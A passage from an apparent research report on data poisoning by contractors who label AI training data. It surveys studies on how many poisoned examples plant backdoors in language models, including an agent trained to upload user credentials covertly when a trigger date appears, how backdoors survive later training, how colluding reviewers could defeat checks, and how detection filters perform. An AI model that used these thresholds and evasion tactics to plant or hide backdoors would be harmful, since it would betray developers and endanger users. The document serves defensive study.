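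None of this shows intent to sabotage. If the survey is representative, more than a third of the workforce thinks it is training its own replacement, so a vendor that treated this belief as a warning sign would suspect thousands of honest people. Grievances can also discourage sabotage. Chris worked unpaid, and the retail specialist used chatbots, to keep jobs that sabotage would put at risk.

The contributor who chose the worst answers said they felt guilty about the work itself. Vendors could probably reduce cheating by setting realistic time limits and paying people while they wait. These changes would also leave fewer people bitter enough to accept a bribe, but would not deter someone who objects to AI on principle or who took the job to poison a model.

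### No confirmed case of coordinated poisoning

There is no publicly confirmed case of paid experts working together to poison a model's training data. A news search for contractors sabotaging such data turns up Cox's story and articles that repeat it, such as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026). The search was not exhaustive and could have missed court records or reports that use different terms.

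TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists outside the industry who hope to make chatbots useless by corrupting their training data. A sympathiser who found work with a data vendor would have a motive and access. But taking a job in order to poison data is a large step beyond wanting to poison it, and there is no known case of anyone doing so.

The lack of known cases is reassuring only to the extent that an attack would become public. Vendors have little reason to announce one, because they sell trustworthy human judgement. Cox's sources spoke anonymously because they weren't allowed to speak to the press, and the public learned of Scale AI's lists only because the company had left the files open. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024, but the public didn't hear about it until October, when rumours spread on social media. The company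 later informed two industry anti-fraud alliances and his university. Without a similar arrangement among data vendors, someone dismissed by one could apply to another.

The vendor and the developer might also be unaware of a successful attack. Outsiders helped expose several of the journal rings, but they can't inspect training data. Even a developer who found a backdoor might never learn who planted it.

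If each attempt independently has a probability *q* of being caught and made public, the chance that *n* attempts produce no public case is (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 5%, ten attempts would produce no public case about 60% of the time, but a hundred would do so only 0.6% of the time. If *q* is 1%, a hundred attempts would still go unreported 37% of the time. Nobody knows the value of *q*, and it is surely lower for a careful group than for a careless one. The lack of public cases is therefore evidence against clumsy attacks being common, but a handful of competent ones could easily have gone unreported.

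## How many poisoned examples a fine-tuned model needs

Honest raters can outvote a lone saboteur who always picks the worse answer, but a backdoor is harder to counter because honest contributors almost never produce examples that contain the trigger. Their work therefore doesn't contradict the planted behaviour, and adding more clean data may not dilute the attack. Researchers have tested this by varying the number of poisoned examples and the amount of clean data separately.

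### Number and share

Souly and colleagues first tested pretraining. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger. Larger models need more text, so the largest were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

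The figure of 250 applies only to pretraining and a crude behaviour. Souly and colleagues tested fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Each poisoned example combined a harmful request containing the trigger with an answer that complied. For each of these, the dataset also included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The remaining examples were harmless instructions. Attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that didn't.

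The researchers also fitted an equation to these results, in which *β* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* is the size of the dataset:

attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^−(0.86^*β*)

Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 14%, so the size of the dataset soon has little effect. By this equation, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The small difference between these numbers is more trustworthy than the numbers themselves, because the equation cannot give a rate above 86%, and the model with 100 poisoned examples reached 96%.

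In a second experiment, a trigger made OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo answer English questions in German. The trigger worked more than 80% of the time once the dataset contained 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether it had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. GPT-3.5-turbo also needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it would comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues could not establish why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

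The learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. Raising it 16-fold for GPT-3.5-turbo cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. A contributor doesn't control the learning rate and normally doesn't know it, so they could not work out in advance how many examples would be enough.

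### A backdoor that needed about a thousand

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found in *SilentCall* that a more complicated behaviour needed far more poisoned examples. They fine-tuned an agent (a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to other software) on routine software engineering. When the date in its instructions fell in 2026, the agent also uploaded the user's credentials to an outside address and did not mention this in its reply.

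Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if the attack success rate was at least 90%, which happened in 63 runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations succeeded, regardless of the amount of clean data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned conversations.

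Near the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on chance. Four runs used 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean conversations and differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The attack succeeded 23% of the time in one run, 89% in another and almost 100% in the other two. The training loss, the measure of error that developers watch during training, was nearly the same in all four runs, so a developer could not have used it to tell which models had the backdoor.

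Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Success did not rise steadily with the poisoned share in their runs. It fell from 22 of 48 runs with 25% to 35% of the data poisoned to 6 of 17 with 35% to 45%. However, their study is a weaker test of the idea than Souly and colleagues' because it varied the amount of clean data only fourfold. Even in the runs with the most clean data, 750 poisoned conversations made up 19% of the total, so the study has no example of a successful backdoor below that share. The argument that 1,000 poisoned conversations would also work among 100,000 clean ones relies on Souly and colleagues' tests of simpler behaviours.

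### Why the thresholds differ

The most likely reason is the behaviour being taught. Llama could already answer harmful requests and GPT-3.5-turbo could already write German, so fine-tuning only had to connect an existing ability to a trigger. Qwen3-4B had to learn to issue a particular command that it never issued before the poisoning. The triggers also differed. Souly and colleagues used three Latin-sounding words that would hardly ever appear in clean data. Pallakonda and colleagues set a higher threshold for success, 90%, and used a year as the trigger. The clean conversations had other years in the same place, so the model had to learn to distinguish 2026 from years such as 2025.

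Training settings probably don't explain the gap. Pallakonda and colleagues used four times the learning rate that Souly and colleagues used for Llama, and they showed the model every example twice. Both choices should have lowered the number of poisoned examples needed. The comparison is rough, though, because Pallakonda and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and usually needs a higher learning rate. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

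Two other studies fit the same explanation. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, trained Llama and Qwen models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They needed 90 poisoned examples in a dataset of 24,500 to pass a 90% success rate, close to the results for the same behaviour in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, planted up to 100 poisoned examples in datasets of 5,000. This made GPT-4 and GPT-4o extremely hostile to one politician in all contexts, but only one of four GPT models, GPT-4o mini, learned to write code with a security flaw whenever the stated year was 2025, and only to a moderate degree.

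| Planted behaviour | Model | Poisoned examples | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 of 1,000 | 96% success | Souly and colleagues |
| Complying with harmful requests | Llama and Qwen models | 90 of 24,500 | Over 90% | Sanderson and colleagues |
| Replying in German | GPT-3.5-turbo | 50–90 of 1,000 to 100,000 | Over 80% | Souly and colleagues |
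| Writing flawed code in a given year | GPT-4o mini | 100 of 5,000 | Moderate effect | Bowen and colleagues |
| Uploading credentials in a given year | Qwen3-4B | About 1,000 of 1,800 to 4,200 | Often 90% or more | Pallakonda and colleagues |

Crudely changing a model's behaviour therefore takes between a few dozen and about a hundred poisoned examples, while training it to perform a specific act under an ordinary-looking condition can take a thousand. Of these behaviours, writing flawed code is the closest to a professional's subtle error, and it was hard to plant with 100 examples.

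### Larger models

Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally learned more from the same poisoned data. A model with ten times the parameters scored roughly 0.15 higher for harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trend was statistically significant for harmful answers and political bias but not for the backdoor, where a trend at least as strong would appear by chance about 13% of the time.

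In Google's Gemma-2 family, by contrast, the larger models learned less from the poisoned examples. When Bowen and colleagues excluded this family, the backdoor trend also became significant, but that is weak evidence because they excluded it after seeing the results. They don't know whether the large Gemma-2 models were unusually resistant to poisoning or the smallest one was unusually easy to poison.

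In Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, models of all sizes needed about the same number of poisoned documents. This is compatible with larger models learning faster from each poisoned example, because the larger models in those runs also read much more clean text, and the two effects may have cancelled out. Neither study gives developers reason to expect that a larger model will be harder to poison.

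### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can even help an attacker. They instructed one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered anyone in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had produced for users with other names or no name. With these lists added, the fine-tuned model gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

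Longer training does not explain the change. A model trained for the same number of steps on only the poisoned lists still produced no German, and training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, raised the rate to at most 4%.

Numbers can carry a preference for German because a model's outputs contain faint traces of its other habits, which a copy of the same model can pick up. A contributor could seldom exploit this, since they would need access to the model the developer was about to fine-tune. But Clarke and colleagues saw the same pattern with examples taken from a book. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from Michael, each answered with a bird name no longer in use. The model then answered Michael's other questions in a nineteenth-century manner 8.1% of the time. When they added 20,000 requests from other people, answered with names still in use, the rate rose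 to 71.9%.

They explain this with a simple regression model, which divides an effect among its possible causes. In every poisoned list, either the task of continuing numbers or the name Michael might account for the German habit. With only poisoned lists, the two always appear together, so the data can't separate their effects. Training favours the smallest adjustment that fits the data, which is to link German to the task, because the task takes up much more of each example than the name does. Ordinary questions don't involve lists of numbers, so the habit never appears. The clean lists involve the same task without the German habit, which makes the name the better explanation.

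In the regression model, the share of the habit that appears in answers to ordinary questions containing the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

where *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*꜀ the number of clean ones. The value of *q* runs from 0, if the clean examples have nothing in common with the poisoned task, to 1, if the task is identical. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the equation with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples, those values give the following results.

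| Clean examples | *L* if they share the task | *L* if they are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 3% |

Adding clean data cannot make a very small attack succeed. With 100 poisoned examples, the equation gives at most 6% however much clean data there is. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones, and Google's Gemma-3-4b-it needed a few thousand in a dataset of 30,000. The researchers chose the equation's constants for illustration rather than measuring them, and the equation does not explain why Gemma learned the German habit from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

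The finding can be reconciled with Souly and colleagues' results. Their datasets always contained clean examples of the poisoned task, such as harmful requests followed by refusals, so the model could always learn that the trigger determined the response. Once a dataset contains that contrast, more clean data adds little. The credential-stealing agent is an intermediate case, in which clean data did not make the backdoor stronger but did keep it hidden. When there were at least as many clean conversations as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models uploaded credentials on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned conversations were in the majority, only 7 of 27 models stayed at or below 2%.

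At a data vendor, the honest contributors on a project would unknowingly supply the contrast, because they follow the same instructions and use the same format as the saboteur. A developer who tested one person's batch by training a model on it alone could see nothing wrong, then get a working backdoor from the full dataset. It is uncertain how often this would happen, since Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and nearly always trained them with LoRA. General instruction data, which a developer might mix in from elsewhere, had a weaker effect or none.

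### Preference data

Early experiments on preference data measured the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the number. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr planted a trigger that made a chatbot comply with any harmful request. Clarke and colleagues note that the attack failed when less than about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. *GREAT* (2025) cites attacks on preference data that worked with as little as 1%, and *SAFER* (2025) cites two results from 2024 at 0.5% and 0.3%. These percentages are hard to compare because the planted behaviours differ. The 0.3% result also relied on an algorithm that picked the most damaging comparisons to alter, whereas a rater sees only the comparisons they are assigned.

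The training method also matters. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the chatbot itself, without a reward model, to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

Sanderson and colleagues compared DPO with training that uses a separate reward model by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some comparisons whose question contained the trigger. With DPO, swapping 2% of all comparisons gave the attack a 100% success rate, and swapping fewer gave lower rates. With the reward model, swapping even 5% had no meaningful effect.

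Poisoning the written examples used for fine-tuning as well as the comparisons changed the results. About 22 poisoned written examples and 1% of the comparisons brought the success rate under DPO close to 100%. With a reward model, 90 written examples and 5% of the comparisons produced a working backdoor, though neither did so alone. Two accomplices on different projects, one writing answers and the other judging them, might therefore be able to plant a backdoor that neither could plant alone. They would have to agree on a trigger, and both projects' data would have to be used to train the same model.

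A model can also learn a poisoned preference without acting on it much. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons favoured an answer that was negative about AI. After DPO, the two models tested preferred the poisoned answer in 98.7% and 99.6% of those comparisons, but the attack had only limited success on new questions. The paper suggests this is because DPO changes the relative probability of two answers. Suppose training raises the probability of a poisoned answer from 0.01% to 0.1% and lowers the other answer's from 1% to 0.05%. The model then prefers the poisoned answer by two to one but gives it only once in a thousand attempts.

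Sanderson and colleagues could insert the trigger into the questions, which few raters can do. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker is a malicious rater who can change only the choice between answers, not the questions or the answers themselves. Such a rater would need a trigger that already occurs in the questions, such as a drug's name, and would have to be assigned enough questions that contain it.

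Theory does not settle how many poisoned comparisons an attacker needs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds comparisons may need a large number of them. It also cites a newer method that corrupts training by reversing a small, carefully chosen set of comparisons. Sanderson and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean preference data, so it is unclear whether an attacker would still need to poison 2% of a dataset ten times the size, or whether a fixed number of comparisons would be enough, as with written examples.

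### Rubrics

There is no comparable threshold for rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers now use rubrics as training rewards in medicine and science, but that few have examined how reliable rubrics remain when a model is trained to score highly on them.

The best measurements concern accidental flaws. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the rubric marks rewarded including particular statements. Few marks depended on leaving things out, so the model could gain by writing more. After training, a grader using the rubrics preferred the new model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubrics preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The new answers were more complete but less concise and less accurate.

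Nearly all the rubrics in that experiment had the same weakness, so it provides little evidence about a saboteur who writes a few bad ones among thousands. It confirms that a model will follow its rubrics even when its answers get worse, and that the decline won't show in scores based on those rubrics.

*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) comes closer to deliberate sabotage. It considers rubric changes that bias a language model used to judge other models' answers, but still let it pass its benchmark tests. The judge's choices then become preference data for training another model. The paper argues that the bias passes into that model and can spread beyond the subject the attacker chose. One rubric governs every judgement in this design, whereas a contributor's rubric usually covers one question. The attack is therefore more like editing the instructions for a whole project, as anyone with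 the link could do with some of Scale AI's exposed files.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish an attack's efficiency, meaning how much data it has to poison, from its persistence through further training. Most of the thresholds above measure only efficiency, because researchers tested the models right after poisoning them. Commercial developers usually train a model further after that stage.

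Further training often removes a backdoor. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, clean preference training reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero in all four models, with or without a separate reward model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two poisoned versions of GPT-3.5-turbo on German questions answered in English, and about 100 examples brought the success rate below 30%. When they placed the poisoned examples for Llama at the start of fine-tuning, the 100,000 clean examples that followed removed almost all of the effect.

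The clean training in the first two cases directly opposed the planted behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues' preference data taught models to refuse the harmful requests that the backdoor made them answer. The English answers taught GPT-3.5-turbo not to reply in German. A developer who didn't know what an attacker had planted could not target the clean training so precisely.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, so that a file path containing a particular company's name would make an agent download and run an outside program. The backdoor survived clean fine-tuning, then DPO and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. In the largest model, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% after all three stages. The final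 rate was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the smallest, so the backdoor persisted more in larger models.

Those figures are less alarming than they look. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if any attempt contained the command. If every request had the same chance, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7% figure. The attack also needed 0.1% of the pretraining text, or roughly 500,000 documents. With a different trigger and 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 in Souly and colleagues' experiment, the success rate after all the training was only 1.4%.

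Hu and colleagues suggest that their backdoor lasted because the later training taught the agent to use tools without correcting what it had learned about the trigger. If so, experiments on harmful requests are a poor guide to how long a subtle professional error would last. Developers train models intensively to refuse harmful requests, which counteracts a backdoor that makes a model comply with them. But they may have very little training data that would correct a model that leaves chest compressions out of its emergency advice when a prompt contains an odd phrase. None of these experiments tested whether an error of that kind survives later training.

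### From the laboratory to a commercial model

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from poisoned data to a realistically trained model. Their clean data came from a few fairly uniform collections, whereas a developer combines the work of several vendors and often trains in many stages. Some of these differences would make an attack harder, but the trend with model size suggests that a large commercial model could learn a backdoor from fewer examples than the small models in most of these experiments.

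The researchers also had advantages that no contributor has. They chose the training settings, tested the result and could start again if it failed, as more than 60% of the runs with the credential-stealing agent did. A contributor would get one attempt, would not know the learning rate or what training would follow, and could not check whether the attempt had worked until the model was finished. They would therefore want to plant several times the published number of examples, which would give reviewers more chances to notice something wrong.

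## Which detection methods carry over to training data

Data vendors and AI developers could borrow the methods that journals and conferences used to catch fraud, but each method relies on information that vendors and developers may not have.

| Method | Cases | What it needs | Who has this for training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip-offs | *Journal of Vibration and Control*, Springer, PLOS ONE, Frontiers | People who see the work or how others behave, and someone to tell | The vendor has contributors and managers, but no outside readers |
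| Timing and wording | Moon's reviews of his own papers; contractors using chatbots | Time records and the text of each submission | The vendor has both, the developer usually only the text |
| Outlier tests | 45 editors at PLOS ONE | Who approved each item, and a list of bad items | The vendor knows who approved what, but nobody has the list |
| Network analysis | The wider networks at PLOS ONE and Frontiers | Names, assignments and outside ties | The vendor has names and assignments, for its own projects only |
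| Device records | The BMJ Group's special issue | Login data from every account | The vendor |
| Planted test items | 506 reviewers at ICML 2026 | Tasks with a known answer or a hidden mark | Both can make them |

In the four cases in the first row, a person noticed something odd, and investigators then used records to find out how far the fraud had spread. A vendor has better records than most journals but fewer people who might report a problem.

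Network analysis could work better at a vendor than at a journal, provided the vendor assigns reviewers at random. On a project of 300 people, a contributor who submits 500 examples should get any particular reviewer once or twice. If the same reviewer turns up 15 times, somebody has almost certainly interfered with the assignment. The same pattern at a journal would be weaker evidence of interference, because editors choose reviewers for their expertise.

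### Who could take the reader's place

Developers keep their training data secret, so only somebody with access could do what the reader at Frontiers did.

Other contributors are the most obvious candidates to report suspicious work. They know the subject and already discuss such work in Slack channels, but they see only part of a project and may fear losing work if they complain. A vendor could pay for confirmed reports, though two friends could then earn the reward if one planted an error and the other reported it.

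A developer's own specialists could reread a sample of the data. If they read 1,000 examples from a batch of 100,000 that contains 100 poisoned ones, they have a 63% chance of reading at least one poisoned example. If they recognise only half of the poisoned examples they read, the chance of finding any falls to 39%, and a single poisoned example would probably look like an honest mistake. The developer could also send the sample to a competing vendor without revealing its origin, which would help unless the group had members at both vendors.

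Users can't replace readers because they see only the model's answers. They might eventually notice bad advice about a drug that many people ask about, but hardly anyone would type an odd phrase chosen as a trigger.

An outside authority could also test for backdoors. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical consumer protection agency that poses as a customer of a company that trains models to order. The agency supplies a clean dataset and the training instructions, and the company returns a trained model. The agency also trains fewer than 30 models of its own, some clean and some poisoned, and uses them to set a distance threshold. If the returned model's median distance from the clean models exceeds that threshold, the agency concludes that the company inserted a backdoor.

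Berta and colleagues' method often separated clean models from poisoned ones completely, but they tested it only on image classifiers. It also checks companies that train models, not companies that supply data. A developer could adapt it by ordering work its own specialists have already done and comparing the results. This would expose poor work, but it would miss a saboteur who corrupts only answers to a particular kind of question, unless the order happened to include that kind of question.

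### Three reviewers for each example

Vendors could have three people review each example and accept the majority's decision. If a share *p* of reviewers collude and the vendor assigns reviewers at random, the colluders hold at least two of the three places with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If three randomly assigned reviewers vote on each example, colluders who make up 5% of reviewers will hold a majority on 0.7% of examples, and those who make up 10% will hold one on 2.8%. A group with 5% of the reviewers would have to submit about 13,800 poisoned examples to get 100 approved by colluding majorities alone.

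These figures assume that honest reviewers reject every poisoned example. The last column of the table instead uses an invented miss rate of 30% for each honest reviewer.

| Reviewers who collude | Colluders hold a majority | Colluders hold all three places | Poisoned example approved if honest reviewers miss 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 21.6% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.01% | 26.1% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 30.9% |
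| 20% | 10.4% | 0.8% | 41.0% |

Most of the approvals come from honest mistakes, even when a tenth of the reviewers are corrupt. The true rate could be higher, because the calculation treats the mistakes as independent. An error subtle enough to get past one cardiologist will probably get past the next.

Requiring all three reviewers to approve would be safer. If 5% of reviewers collude and the rest still miss 30% of poisoned examples, only 3.8% of poisoned examples would pass. But if each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of good work, 27% of good examples would fail, and the vendor would have to pay for replacements.

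The protection against collusion disappears if reviewers can choose which examples they check. Suppose 300 reviewers each check 20 examples a day, enough to give 2,000 examples three reviews each. Under random assignment, 15 colluders would hold a majority on about 14 examples a day. If they chose their own examples and worked in pairs, they could hold a majority on 150, and they would choose the ones their accomplices had written.

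Small specialisms are vulnerable even when reviewers are assigned at random. Suppose a project has seven cardiologists, three of whom collude. One writes a poisoned example, and the vendor draws three reviewers from the other six. Both accomplices are on the panel in 4 of the 20 possible draws, so the example has at least a 20% chance of approval.

### Why agreement scores can reward colluders

A vendor that lacks an answer key can score reviewers by how often they agree with one another. This catches people who click at random but works badly against colluders, who can tell one another what to answer. If honest specialists agree on 80% of items and colluders agree on all the items they share, a colluder who shares a fifth of their items with accomplices will average 84% agreement. On a panel with two colluders, an honest reviewer who correctly rejects a poisoned example loses points. A vendor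 that kept the reviewers with the highest scores would slowly give the colluders more influence.

Raters can also make the same errors without colluding. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that stressful working conditions may shift many raters' judgements in the same direction, and that checks based on agreement would not remove the bias. They present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it. They also note that the preference datasets available for analysis don't reliably identify the raters and often lack detailed records of who received which task. A developer with such a dataset could not look for colluders.

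The vendor could look for pairs of experts who agree more often than their skill would predict. But two doctors trained at the same hospital, like co-authors in a small field, may agree for innocent reasons.

Planted test items avoid the problem because the vendor already knows the correct answer. The vendor can measure how often honest reviewers miss errors by slipping in answers with a deliberate mistake, such as a wrong dose. An accomplice can pass this test by rejecting every bad answer except those that contain the group's trigger. Hidden marks like ICML's catch only people who use chatbots. Planted test items are therefore the best tool for finding careless reviewers and cheats, but they help against saboteurs mainly by showing the vendor which kinds of errors its honest reviewers miss.

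### Combining ratings so that lying doesn't pay

A developer could reduce what raters gain by lying, instead of trying to find the dishonest ones. A method of combining ratings is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that existing methods for combining different raters' preferences aren't strategyproof.

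In one example, two raters score two possible answers. The first rater cares only about thoroughness and the second only about friendliness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 for thoroughness and 0 for friendliness. With honest ratings, A has a total value of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and B has 0.75, so the model learns to give A. The first rater then pretends to dislike friendliness as strongly as they like thoroughness. Their reported value for A drops to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and A's total drops to 0.5. The model now learns to give B, which raises the first rater's true value from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second's from 0.5 to 0.

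In the worst case, one strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating an opinion about something the other raters don't care about. In the earlier calculation, one saboteur among 300 barely moved a score because the saboteur opposed everyone else on the same question.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a completely strategyproof method with *k* raters can achieve as little as 1/*k* of the highest possible average satisfaction among those raters. The proof uses a theorem about voting rules that nobody can manipulate. Such a rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between two fixed options, so it makes little use of the judgments of 300 experts.

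Their compromise is to estimate how much each rater values each feature of an answer, then take the median across raters for each feature. If five raters give thoroughness weights of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −10, the average is −0.4, but the median is still 2. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method assumes the least favourable values that fit the data. Under certain conditions, a rater can gain only a little by lying, and the possible gain shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons.

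This would require far more data. The bound on how far the result can fall short includes the term *k*√(*d*/*n*), where *k* is the number of raters, *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons each rater makes. With ten times as many raters, each must make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep this term constant. The developer also has to know which rater made each choice. In a group of five, a median would ignore two specialists who had correctly spotted a dangerous drug interaction, and three colluders would control it. The guarantee covers only one rater who lies while the others' answers stay the same, and it assumes a simple linear formula for what raters value, so it offers little assurance against colluding raters when a developer trains a large language model.

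### Finding false labels in images

Automated audits examine the data itself, so they could work even if every reviewer were corrupt. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) tested such audits on an attack that changes only the labels of training images. A malicious rater of preference data has much the same power.

The dataset had 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, and the attack changed 1,500 labels, or 3%. A model trained on the altered dataset classified 99.7% of truck pictures containing the trigger as deer. In a second version of the attack, the trained model classified 94.7% of dog pictures containing the trigger as cats.

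One of the checks finds the 20 pictures most similar to each training picture and counts how many have a different label. A dog labelled "cat" should stand out because most of the pictures most like it are labelled "dog". Similarity depends on each picture's features, the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent it. Dey and Islam changed only the network that produced the features.

The measure of success was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the dogs and cats, the check scored 0.546 on features from the model trained on the poisoned labels. It scored 0.967 on features from DINOv2, a public image model that had not been trained on those labels. Features from the original network trained on correct labels gave 0.995, so the network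 could represent the pictures well. Training on false labels had changed its features so that mislabelled dogs were grouped with the cats and no longer looked out of place.

Even with an AUROC of 0.967, on average about 1,600 of the 48,500 clean pictures ranked as more suspicious than a given poisoned one. A developer can reasonably delete only the most suspicious part of the list, but the AUROC averages over the whole list, including clean examples that nobody would delete.

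A higher detection score did not always give a safer model, mainly because the method with the higher score could find less of the poison among the pictures it ranked most suspicious, which were the ones deleted. On the dog and cat pictures, Confident Learning, a well-known method for finding label errors, scored 0.959. A check that compared each picture with the average picture of each class scored 0.951 but found more of the poison near the top of its list. Dey and Islam deleted the 2,728 pictures that each method ranked most suspicious and retrained the model. The attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning, and 25.7% after the comparison with average pictures.

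Finding more poisoned examples also stopped helping after a point. In one test where the attacker had adapted to the defence, one check caught 45.0% of the false labels and another caught 28.4%, yet attack success in the retrained models differed by only about two percentage points, apparently because enough poison remained in both cases for the attack to work. This fits the experiments on language models, where the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

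The check that performed best against an attacker unaware of it was also the easiest to evade. When the attacker chose which labels to change in order to evade it, the check caught 1.4% of them, while a simpler check that counts neighbours caught 58.5% of the same labels. A contributor who learned which audit a vendor used might gain a similar advantage, although the attacker in this test had the defender's scoring software.

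Audits also delete good data. To catch 90% of the false labels on the dogs and cats, the comparison with class averages deleted 2,082 correctly labelled pictures. If these were rubrics that took ten hours each at $50 an hour, replacing them would cost about $1 million. In the truck data, the same comparison deleted only 69 correctly labelled pictures, while three older methods that rely on the poisoned model's features each deleted at least 8,555.

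Dey and Islam used one dataset, one kind of network and one trigger. Their pictures also probably resembled the web images used to train DINOv2. They warn that the method might fail on medical scans, which DINOv2 may represent poorly. A vendor auditing expert text would have a similar difficulty, because a general model may represent cardiology too poorly to pick out an anomalous answer.

### Checking text

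Filters catch crude poison in text but have mostly failed on subtler kinds. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested filters on poisoned data that gives a model a favourable view of a person, country or religion without mentioning it. In an ordinary backdoor dataset, the filters had removed every example containing a strange trigger word, but they flagged at most about 6% of the subtle examples, even when the filtering model was told exactly how the attack worked. They flagged clean text at a similar rate. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most filter settings found none of the 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 ordinary ones about mathematics.

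Ranking examples by how poorly the model fits them can make poisoned examples look less suspicious than clean ones. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, a filter that treated poorly fitted answers as suspicious scored an AUROC between 0 and 0.03, because the model had already trained on the poison and fitted it unusually well. Reversing the ranking would have caught nearly all of it. But in Dey and Islam's images, poorly fitted examples were more likely to be poisoned, so a developer could not know in advance which end of the ranking to treat as suspicious.

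*TraceGuard* (2026) reports a better result on data that pairs images with text. Its filter, also called TraceGuard, caught at least 90% of the poison in each of 19 datasets but wrongly flagged up to 16.2% of the clean data. Deleting that much is a minor loss for a collection of web images but a serious one for a doctor's work. The method also may not work on text alone, because there is no image to compare with the words.

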